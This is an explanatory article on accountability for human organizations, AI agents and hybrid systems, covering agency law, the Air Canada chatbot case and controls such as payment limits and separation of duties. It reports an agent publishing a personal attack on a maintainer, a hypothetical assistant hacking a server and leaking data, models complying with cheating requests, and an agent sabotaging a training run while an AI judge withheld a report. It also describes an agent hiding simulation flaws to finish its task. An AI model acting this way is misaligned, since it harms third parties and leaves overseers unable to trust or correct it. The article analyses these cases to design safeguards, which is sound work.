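# Accountability in human organizations, AI systems and hybrid human-AI systems

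## What accountability is, and the three kinds of system

Accountability is a relation between one party that acts and another that can demand an explanation of the act, judge it and attach consequences. A clerk is accountable to a manager, a minister to parliament, and a company to its regulator. Lawyers and political scientists developed the idea for people and human organizations. Companies now also give work to AI systems that send messages, write code and move money, sometimes with no person approving each step. Researchers in law, philosophy and computer science disagree about how much of this relation still holds when an AI system does the work.

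The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required the property holders of his realm to give a count of what they possessed, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. Subjects then accounted to their king, whereas in modern usage authorities mostly account to citizens. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses Magna Carta to illustrate accountability, and it is an early case of a ruler having to answer to others. Clause 61 of the 1215 charter had the barons elect twenty-five of their number. If four of these learned of an offence by the king or his officials, they could report it to him and demand immediate redress. If he gave none, the twenty-five could use soldiers to enforce the charter "with all their might".

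### The actor and the forum

Much recent writing on accountability and AI starts from a definition that Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote with the institutions of the European Union in mind. An *actor* must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. To count as accountability, a case must have all seven elements that Bovens identifies in the definition: the relationship, the obligation, the explaining and justifying, the conduct at issue, the questions, the judgment and the possible consequences.

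That rules out several things often called accountability. An agency that puts its files online is transparent, but it is not being held to account unless a particular forum reads the files and can question the agency about them. A ministry that consults the public before it acts is responsive, but accountability in this sense comes after the fact. Control is not enough either, because a manager can steer an employee for years with orders and bonuses without ever asking for a justification.

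The forum is often the *principal*, the person or body that gave the actor its task or power. Parliament, for example, delegates to a minister and later questions the minister. But a forum can also judge an actor to whom it delegated nothing, as when a court tries a defendant or a medical tribunal hears a case against a doctor. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) treats forum and principal as one for simplicity, which does no harm for its purposes. It is safer to separate them when comparing kinds of system, because the people an AI system injures often have no connection to whoever put it into use.

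Scholars disagree about how to define accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organizations alone, whose author found 113 distinct conceptions. The disagreement most relevant to AI is whether accountability requires consequences. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He still prefers the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may be very good at getting redress, and because forums sometimes reward. Kun says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction.

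The choice of definition matters a good deal for software. A program can keep a log and produce an explanation on request, so an AI system comes fairly close to meeting the looser definition. Bovens's definition also requires that the actor can face consequences, and it is much less obvious what consequences an AI system could face. His stricter definition is better for comparing people and software because it includes the element on which they differ most.

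Novelli and colleagues identify three conditions for such a relation to exist. The first, *authority recognition*, means that the principal grants the actor authority to serve its interests and the actor accepts that it will have to answer for how it does so. Without that acceptance, any report the actor gives is voluntary. *Interrogation* means exposure to outside scrutiny, so someone who answers only to herself is not accountable. *Limitation of power* means that the forum's monitoring restrains what the actor does with the delegated task. An elected mayor meets all three conditions. Voters gave her the office and she knows she must answer to them at the next election, opponents and reporters question her in the meantime, and the prospect of losing keeps her from treating the city budget as her own. It is harder to say whether software recognizes authority in this sense or merely follows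 instructions that mention it.

They then break an accountability relation into seven features, each of which answers a question. Here are the seven with their examples from elections and courts, slightly shortened.

| Feature | Question | In an election | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Electoral accountability | Juridical accountability |
| Range | About what? | Political direction, laws, recruitment | Conduct, omissions, decisions |
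| Agent (the actor) | Who? | Representatives, leaders, parties | People, legal persons, states |
| Forum | To whom? | Voters, taxpayers | Courts, other individuals or bodies |
| Standard | According to what? | Reliability, coherence, ideology | Legal rules and precedents |
| Process | How? | Public debate, the vote | Judicial review |
| Implications | What follows? | Loss of office, reputation or funding | Reparations, fines, detention |

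In their example from AI, the actor is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. A customer who suspects that discriminatory data lowered her credit score asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised.

### Responsibility, liability and good behaviour

Ordinary speech swaps accountability freely with three of its neighbours. An invented case pulls them apart.

A visitor to a boarding kennel carelessly leaves the gate open and drives home, and nobody ever finds out she did it. One dog runs out and bites a cyclist. A second dog has the same open gate in front of it but stays in the yard. The kennel's manager was on leave that day and had left everything in good order, but she has to explain the incident to the kennel's owner, who can dismiss her. The kennel's insurer pays the cyclist's medical bills.

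The visitor is *responsible* because her carelessness led to the bite, though no one will ever ask her about it. The manager is *accountable* because she has to explain the bite and may lose her job over it, even though she did not cause it and owes the cyclist nothing. The insurer is *liable*, which means that it has a legal duty to pay. It had no part in the harm, and no one asks it to justify its conduct. The second dog behaved well, but none of these three terms applies to it.

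Scholars have also used other examples to distinguish responsibility from accountability. Cranefield and Oren repeat one from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet, and later marry, because a passenger on a bus did not take the empty seat between them. The passenger is responsible for the marriage but will never have to account for it. Conversely, Novelli and colleagues point out that under strict liability (liability without fault), someone can be accountable without being morally responsible. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that a society may choose whom to hold accountable based on their ability to pay, their ability to explain what happened or their place in a hierarchy. Businesses use the distinction in a standard chart called the RACI matrix, on which several people may be "responsible" for an activity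 because they do the work, while exactly one is "accountable" because she makes the final decision.

These notions are still related. Cooper and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person deserves blame for a harm when she caused it by a faulty act, and they argue that someone who deserves blame in this sense is almost always among the actors who must answer for the harm. Responsibility can also mean *answerability*, which is closer to accountability than blame is. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term for the obligation to give one's reasons. The person who directs an AI system must first give her reasons, and she is open to blame only if they are inadequate.

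Where AI is concerned, the most confusion comes from treating good behaviour as accountability. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement by which a forum can call the official to account. The first sense is popular and vague. By Dubnick's count, 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 had the word in their titles, and most of them hardly mentioned it again. A vendor can likewise call its AI system accountable because the system is accurate, fair and well documented. Those qualities are good, but neither they nor any amount of testing can establish who has to answer when the system goes wrong.

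### Legal persons

The insurer in the kennel case can owe money because the law treats it as a person. A *legal person* is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, sue and be sued. An entity does not need a mind or a conscience to qualify. Its legal status gives claimants a party with assets against which they can bring their claims.

Forums find this convenient because of what scholars call the problem of many hands, which Bovens describes in his earlier article. Many people handle decisions in a large organization, some of them have left by the time a failure comes to light, and outsiders can seldom work out who contributed what. A court can avoid this problem by holding the organization itself to account for the collective result. Most Western countries accept such corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, but are somewhat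 reluctant to apply it to the state's own bodies. When Bovens wrote, only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted the criminal liability of both central and local government.

AI systems lack this status, and whether the law should ever give it to them is a separate dispute. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for now, no one can sue, fine or imprison an AI system. One of the 27 AI professionals whose interviews the paper analyses compared the situation to a dog bite, after which the victim sues the owner. That remedy depends on finding the owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a perfect record of what an AI system did leaves the victim with no one to sue if it doesn't lead to a legal person.

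### Three kinds of system

A *human organization* is one in which people make the decisions, even if they use ordinary software to do their work. An accounting firm that uses spreadsheets and email is still a human organization.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. For example, it can send an email or make a transfer itself instead of drafting text for someone else to use. An *AI-only system* consists of one or more AI agents that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each action.

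In a *hybrid system* people and AI systems both shape the same decision, as when a program scores loan applications and a loan officer decides. (Writers on organizations sometimes use "hybrid" for any joint arrangement of people and machinery, which would cover every factory and most offices. The narrower sense is more useful here.)

The boundaries between the three kinds of system are blurred. Novelli and colleagues borrow a scale of autonomy with seven levels: manual control, action support, shared control, decision support, blended decision-making, automated decision-making and full automation. Human organizations are at one end, AI-only systems are at the other, and the hybrids in between vary widely. A system can also move along the scale without anyone deciding that it should. If the loan officer routinely approves every score without reading it, the bank's system is still officially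 a hybrid but operates almost like an AI-only system.

"AI-only" describes how a system operates, not who owns it. Such a system ordinarily has a *developer*, the organization that built and trained it, and a *deployer*, the organization or person that put it to work and gave it access to accounts and tools. These parties can be hard to identify. Nguyen and colleagues examine an incident involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a prominent Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him, faster than anyone could have stepped in. The agent had GitHub and X accounts and its own blog, all under an identity that passed for human. It had an operator, but for more than a week nobody could identify them, so the agent was the only visible actor.

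Scholars dispute whether any system has no people behind it. In Kun's account of accountable AI, the forum questions a responsible party who answers for the system, which assumes that such a party exists. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave no actor who could fill that role, and that no effort will produce one until the arrangement changes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that if people came to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, the custom could outlive the AI's owner. That case is hypothetical, though, and the OpenClaw operator existed but was out of view.

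Some researchers would also count software as a party to the relation. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues' (2024) survey of 67 articles, lists "algorithmic actors" beside individuals and organizations among the entities that a forum might hold to account. Cranefield and Oren want software agents that can give accounts and demand them from one another. In their invented scenario, though, rescue robots working after an earthquake explain a late delivery to a human operator, who later has to answer to a supervisor. The claim that accountability must always lead back to identifiable human beings does not follow from this example and needs its own argument.

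### Authority, scope and consequences

People, programs and mixtures of the two can all be compared on authority, scope and consequences. *Authority* is the recognized right to act or decide on behalf of another. It is easily confused with *capability*, which is what the actor is able to do. An AI agent that holds a company's banking password can pay anyone, even if its deployer meant it to pay only twelve suppliers. *Scope* is the range of actions the actor may take, within limits such as a maximum sum or a list of approved payees. *Consequences* are what follows from the forum's judgment, such as payment, dismissal, imprisonment, shutdown or correction.

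The political scientist Staffan Lindberg ties the three together in an account that Cranefield and Oren summarize. One party gives another the power to make some decisions within a definite domain. By doing so, the first party gains the right to ask the second for a justification and to impose a sanction if it gives none. The sanction may be to take the power back.

Suppose a furniture company buys timber from the same supplier every month. A forged invoice for $40,000 arrives by email, with the supplier's name and logo and a new bank account number. The company pays, and the money is gone before anyone notices.

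In the first version of the story, an accounts clerk reads the invoice, enters the payment and sends it. In the second, the company has given this job to an AI agent it bought from a software developer. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with the purchase orders and pays them from the company's account, and no person approves individual payments. In the third, the agent reads and compares the same documents but cannot release money. It queues the payment with a note recommending approval, and the clerk clicks "approve".

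The forgery and the amount lost are the same in all three cases. In each, the finance director wants to know why the money was paid, and the real timber supplier is still owed $40,000.

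## How authority is granted

To judge the $40,000 loss, the furniture company's finance director has to know who had authority to make the payment. In the version with the clerk, that authority passed to her in three steps. The owners elected a board of directors, the board appointed the finance director, and the finance director gave the clerk her job. At each step, one party granted a power, another accepted it along with certain duties, and someone kept the right to take it back. Authority in a public body, such as a licensing office, is granted in much the same way, except that it starts with a statute.

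| Step | What passes | What the recipient accepts | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners to board | The power to run the company | A duty to act carefully and loyally for the company | The owners, by voting directors out |
| Board to finance director | Control of the company's money within a budget | A similar duty, and reporting to the board | The board |
| Finance director to clerk | The task of paying suppliers' invoices | The job and its instructions | The finance director, for the company |
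| Statute to licensing official | The power to grant or refuse licences | The office, and the criteria in the statute | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Official to deputy | Some of those decisions, if the statute allows it | The same criteria | The official |

Nobody in the chain can pass on more authority than they have. If the board has not let the finance director borrow money for the company, she cannot authorize the clerk to take out a loan. The clerk acts for the company, not for the finance director who hired her, so the clerk keeps her authority when the finance director resigns.

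Lawyers analyse much of the company's side with *agency law*, the rules on when one person's acts count legally as another's. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of the US rules, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. An agent in this sense is a person, unlike an AI agent. The agent takes on duties to be loyal, to stay within her authority and to obey lawful instructions. With a few exceptions, the principal can revoke the authority and the agent can renounce it, even if their contract forbids it. The change takes effect once the other party has notice.

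### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

An agent has *actual authority* when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to take the action. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a textbook for US law students, gives the example of a bike shop owner who hands an assistant five dollars and asks for a cup of coffee. The assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the shop. She probably had no actual authority, because it is hard to interpret a request for coffee as a request for the machine. Actual authority does cover steps that the principal didn't expressly permit but the task requires, which lawyers call *implied authority*. If the owner tells a driver to take a package across the country, the driver may also buy gasoline at the owner's expense.

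Courts sometimes find that a person had authority to sign some documents for someone else but not others. Frank Koricic had for years signed medical papers for his elderly mother with her agreement. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers without discussing them with her. They included an optional agreement to take all disputes to arbitration. In 2009 the Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the papers the home required for admission, but not the optional agreement.

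*Apparent authority* protects outsiders, who usually can't see what the principal told the agent. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief traces back to something the principal did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (c. 2006) gives an old example involving Thomas Edison's recording company. The company's agent was authorized to hire singers for live recitals only if their pay depended on the takings, but he promised them unconditional pay, as was normal in the music business. The court held the company to the promise because the singers could not have guessed at the restriction.

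DeMott compares this with a case in which the outsider was too trusting. A man with a recoveryexpress.com email address bought old railcars from CSX Transportation, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address. The court decided that a company email address was not enough to let him commit the company to a contract, since otherwise even a night watchman who had one could make the same contracts as the president.

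Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the furniture company dismisses a buyer and doesn't tell its suppliers, a supplier who reasonably believes she still buys for the company may be able to hold it to her next order.

*Ratification* grants authority for an act after it has been done. As lawyers explain in a post on Mondaq, a legal news site, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act may count as having authorized it. If the owner of the bike shop learns what the espresso machine cost and keeps it to sell coffee to customers, he will find it hard to refuse to pay for it.

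### When the recipient is software

DeMott argues that a program cannot be a principal or an agent in this legal sense, because it is not a legal person. US agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee's wrong by showing that she was on a "frolic" of her own. On DeMott's account, the user of a malfunctioning program has no such defence, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. The furniture company would therefore have fewer ways to avoid liability for its software than for its clerk.

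DeMott was writing about programs that followed fixed rules. The lawyers on Mondaq, who have current AI agents in mind, also doubt that courts will treat them as independent legal actors, though they call the question of who is responsible unsettled in the United States. (In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court let plaintiffs argue that the company supplying the software was itself the agent.)

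An AI agent also takes on no legal duty by producing the sentence "I'll take care of it". Novelli and colleagues set the condition that the actor must accept that it will have to answer for its conduct. At least in law, this condition can therefore apply only to people and organizations around the software, such as the deployer.

The AI agent has instructions and credentials instead of accepted authority. The furniture company's instructions are to pay invoices that match purchase orders, and the credential is the login to its bank account. The bank checks only the login, not the instructions. The company can take the authority back simply by canceling the login, which works whether or not the software has "notice." But if the company deletes the instructions and leaves the login active, the software can still pay people.

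The Mondaq lawyers suggest how courts might apply the old categories of authority to this arrangement. A command or a setting could count as express authority, and a user who repeatedly lets the software do a kind of task without stepping in might give it implied authority. This is sensible because actual authority has always depended partly on the principal's words and conduct. But actual authority also depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them, and software may not interpret instructions the way such a person would.

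The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, an opinion piece by the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of a woman whose AI assistant is supposed to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. According to its reasoning log, it would normally have checked with her first, but she was presumably asleep and the class might fill up. A human assistant could not reasonably claim that a request to book a class implied permission to break into a server.

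Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026) warns that these may not work on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists, like lawyers, have good methods for making an agent do what its principal wants and no more, but have paid too little attention to the agent's loyalty and to third parties who deal with it. The furniture company's timber supplier, for example, needs to know whether an order from the company's software is valid.

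US law largely settles that question for contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates an action or responds to one without a person's review. Under Massachusetts's version of the act's central rule, the Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what the terms were. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. If the furniture company's software orders timber and the supplier's software accepts, the two companies have a contract.

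In these cases, the people who program and use the machines supply the intention that contract law requires. The word "agent" is therefore misleading, and DeMott points out that the Act's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a machine and a tool. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. The Act protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's software, for instance by ordering 1,000 chairs instead of 100. She can cancel the order if the software gave her no chance to correct it, provided that she reports the error promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. A company whose own software errs mostly has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which depends on a human's state of mind. In Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading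 program made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate because of a glitch, and the court examined what the programmer had intended. According to the Business Times article, this approach worked because the program did exactly what its code prescribed. An AI agent can make a choice that no programmer considered, in which case there may be no relevant intention to examine.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

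Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that excluded applications after travel. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back to Vancouver for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way.

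Moffatt applied on November 17 and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and took the claim to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that its contract terms excluded the claim, and that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected these defences. He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" was Rivers's reading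 of a defence that the airline had not explained, although the Business Times piece attributes it to the airline.

Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation rather than agency, so he did not have to ask whether Air Canada had authorized the chatbot to promise refunds. He found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money. The chatbot was part of the website, the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and a customer had no reason to check one part of it against another. Rivers rejected the airline's defence based on contract terms because it had not produced the contract. He awarded $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. A small-claims ruling sets no binding precedent, but the result fits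 DeMott's view that software is an instrument of its user.

### Powers that belong to an official

A company can generally choose which employee or program pays its bills. A public official often can't delegate so freely, because a statute gives her power to the holder of her office, and a legislature that picks a particular official presumably wants that official's judgment. Administrative law generally bars her from handing the decision to someone else unless the statute allows it, expressly or by implication. A clause that lets her delegate to a deputy doesn't obviously cover a program, which is not a person and holds no office. Air Canada had to stand by its chatbot's answer, but if a program with no legal authority refuses someone a licence, the applicant can argue that nobody with the power to decide has made a decision.

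*Accountability*, part of the Australian Government's guidance for agencies that use AI, gives advice that is consistent with this principle, though it does not state the principle explicitly. Agencies should consider how to build the AI so that it fits the scope of the official's discretion and the legislation that gives her authority. They should also consider how to make sure she takes into account everything the law requires, and whether she can override the AI's output. Where appropriate, she should make the final judgment, for example by analysing the information from the AI before she decides.

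Software can still sort data and recommend an outcome. The problem arises when the licensing official adopts every recommendation without reading it, like the loan officer who approves every score. The guidance's most useful advice may therefore be to consider what records to keep of the official's own reasoning when a decision calls for discretion. A legislature that wants a program to decide can pass a law that permits this and treats the result as the official's decision.

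### Vague instructions

A person who delegates to software also chooses how much to spell out. If a manager tells a program to lie, a forum can later confront her with the order. If she only asks it for higher profits, she can deny that she wanted it to lie. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such vagueness makes dishonest requests easier. It reports 13 experiments, which had more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

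In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

- Some wrote an explicit rule for each number, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one.
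- Some trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes.
- Some set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with training examples and 15% with the dial. The researchers had not expected the drop with explicit rules, where participants still had to state the lie in full. In a second study of 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

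The experiments support the worry about vague instructions strongly for goal dials but only slightly for written prompts, and most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a language model, GPT-4. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from GPT-4 than from the human agent. In a later experiment, participants reported earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and machines 82.9%, a small but real difference.

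The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they followed the instructions. The human agents were paid to comply, yet they carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die game, against 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game the figures were 26% and 61%. If an instruction depends on an employee's acceptance, the employee can also refuse it, and many of these people did, even though it cost them money. The stakes were small and the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

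### Agents that delegate to other agents

An AI agent can also write instructions for other AI agents. In law, a person whom a human agent appoints to do part of the principal's work is called a *subagent*. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent may appoint a subagent only if she has authority to do so, and she is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An AI agent cannot bear that responsibility, so the deployer has to decide in advance whether it may delegate.

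Suppose the furniture company's agent divides its work among three sub-agents. The first reads invoices, the second compares them with purchase orders, and the third, which runs on another firm's service, sends the payments. The finance director told the main agent to pay known suppliers and hold any invoice with new bank details, but the main agent shortens this to "pay approved invoices" when it briefs the third sub-agent. The forged invoice matches a purchase order, so the second sub-agent approves it. The third then pays it, because the main agent didn't pass on the instruction to hold invoices with new bank details.

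The finance director now tries to reconstruct what happened. All three sub-agents used the company's one banking login, so the bank's records show only that the company paid. The other firm keeps its own logs, which she may have no right to see. The Business Times article lists a model builder, a toolmaker, a platform, a cloud host, a deployer and a user behind a typical agent, each of which controls only part of it. Switching off the main agent may not have stopped the payments, because a sub-agent that still has the login can go on paying invoices.

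Managers in human chains of command often garble instructions too. But the finance director can ask the clerk who made a payment where the order came from, and the clerk may remember. To get as much information from software, the company would need to store the exact wording of every instruction that one agent passes to another and record which agent sent it. It would also have to give each sub-agent its own credential, which expires when the main agent's does.

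## How the scope of action is limited

The furniture company's clerk is authorized to pay invoices that match a purchase order, but her banking login also lets her pay her landlord or empty the account. Almost all employees can do more than they are authorized to do, and employers tolerate this because other things limit what employees do. The clerk knows from her job description which payments she is allowed to make, and there is much she doesn't know how to do. She also works slowly enough that she can make only a few bad payments before somebody reads the bank statement, and she expects somebody to read it.

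An AI agent has instructions in place of a job description, but the other restraints are weaker or missing. A model that reads invoices can often write software too, and it can work all night. Its deployer can't rely on fear of discovery either, because the people and organizations around the software bear the consequences of a bad payment. DeBardeleben (2026) calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. The main limit on an agent is therefore which accounts, files and tools the deployer connects it to.

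The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organizations that deploy agents, distinguishes two properties of an agent that a deployer can adjust. An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Its *autonomy* is how much it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that diagnoses software faults might be free to search any file but unable to change one, which gives it a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that controls a whole computer has a very large action-space, since it can do whatever a person could do at the keyboard.

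The framework offers "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for action-space, which blurs a useful distinction. If an administrator accidentally gives an invoice agent access to the payroll, the agent's capability grows but its authority doesn't. The framework's practical advice still respects this difference, because it recommends that deployers block a forbidden tool with access controls instead of a prompt telling the agent not to use it. An agent may misread a prompt, much as an employee may misread a job description, but an access control blocks the tool regardless.

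### Payment limits

Suppose the company caps each payment at $10,000. The clerk makes ten payments a day, so she can send out at most $100,000 a day. An agent that makes 1,000 payments an hour can send out $10 million an hour under the same cap. The cap would have stopped the forged invoice for $40,000, but it does little against a large number of smaller ones.

As long as the account holds enough money, the most the company can lose is:

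payment cap × payments per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

When software makes payments, the company has to set a *rate limit* to restrict the number per hour, which stays low without planning when people make them. The company can also set a *cumulative limit*, which caps the total amount paid regardless of the number of payments.

| Limits in force | Most the agent can pay in one hour | Most it can pay in 24 hours |
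|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a payment | $10 million | $240 million |
| The same, and one payment every six minutes | $100,000 | $2.4 million |
| The same, and $100,000 a day in total | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The cumulative limit holds even if nobody is watching, but on its own it would let the agent use up the day's allowance in 36 seconds. The rate limit spreads those ten payments over about an hour, so someone has a chance to notice the first before the agent makes the last.

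These limits also delay genuine payments. If sixty invoices fall due at the end of the month, an agent that pays one every six minutes needs six hours to pay them all, and it may reach the daily total first. The company should therefore base the limits on its payment history and let a named person raise them when necessary. It should also apply limits to the bank account as a whole, because three agents with a daily limit of $100,000 each can together lose $300,000 a day.

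In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, and financial firms published a framework they had developed for checks of this kind, called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for agents that may initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia explains in *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* that such agents act "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", so the safeguards have to work in real time. The framework isn't binding, and another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), notes that it doesn't count as regulatory guidance either.

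### A simulation that has to finish

Payments are easy to limit because a bank can count them. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a harder case, in which an agent could do damage with the permissions it needs for its job.

The agent has to rescue a set of physics simulations that failed on a supercomputer. It can read the output, change the settings and resubmit the job. Suppose the run failed because of a real physical instability, or because a conservation diagnostic showed drift in a quantity that should stay constant, such as total energy. The agent could add numerical damping to smooth out violent swings, loosen the convergence tolerance so that the program accepts a rougher answer at each step, or drop the diagnostic. Any of these might complete the task while hiding evidence that the scientists need.

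A human scientist could take the same shortcuts, but she knows they may cause her trouble later. Making the agent better at prediction does not solve the problem. DeBardeleben points out that a system may correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a flaw and still choose it if the deployment gives a large enough reward for finishing.

He proposes seven controls: least-privilege tools, sandboxed execution, dual control, immutable logging, uncertainty gates, rollback and stop, and continuous evaluation. He anticipates the objection that this is ordinary operational safety under a new name and largely accepts it, but argues that the controls make the deployer's responsibility take effect before the agent acts, whereas legal liability mostly arises afterwards. The simulation is hypothetical, so it illustrates the problem without showing how often agents take such shortcuts or how well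 the controls prevent them. But human organizations have long used most of these controls, and their weaknesses there are well known.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving an actor only the access that its task requires. A hotel gives a cleaner a key card that opens the rooms on her floor but not the safe. The furniture company can let its agent pay only its twelve suppliers, using a list that the agent cannot edit. The list has to include bank account numbers, because the forged invoice carried the real supplier's name.

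Access tends to accumulate. An administrator widens it to deal with an emergency, and nobody narrows it again. Each extension may look reasonable when it is granted, so DeBardeleben recommends audits that cover long periods. Least privilege also cannot take away access that the task requires. The agent that rescues simulations, for example, has to be able to change the settings.

IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. This resembles the legal principle that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. The rule is sensible, but it often allows too much. For example, a company might set a clerk's permissions for someone who makes ten payments a day, but an agent with the same permissions can make 1,000 an hour.

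### Separation of duties and second approval

In many accounts departments, the person who enters a supplier's bank details cannot release payments, so a thief needs an accomplice. Accountants call this *separation of duties*.

DeBardeleben divides the simulation work in a similar way. A *proposer* drafts a change to the settings. A *critic* examines the change and the diagnostic evidence, and checks whether the change alters the scientific meaning of the run. A *policy gate* holds sensitive changes for further approval. An *executor* then makes the change in a confined workspace, and an *auditor* later searches the record for weakened checks or expanding authority.

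People can defeat such an arrangement by colluding, but two AI models can fail together without any contact, because models trained on similar material by similar methods tend to share some blind spots. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. The experiments are good evidence that a second model is not automatically an independent check.

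Using models from different companies helps somewhat. A Los Alamos system called URSA can give several agents the same task, keep their first answers separate and then have them review one another's work. But the models may still miss the same errors, and DeBardeleben thinks the strongest separation also requires giving the agents different information and powers.

A second model that compares a forged invoice with the purchase order will probably approve it, whoever built the model, because the supplier's name and the amount both match. Someone who phones the supplier on the number already on file will discover the fraud. The call works because it uses information the forger does not control. A program that checked the account number against a trusted record would have the same advantage.

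A *second approval*, such as the second signature required on some cheques, is a simpler version of the same idea. IMDA recommends that deployers require a person's approval at important points, including before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as deleting data or making payments) or unusual (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median).

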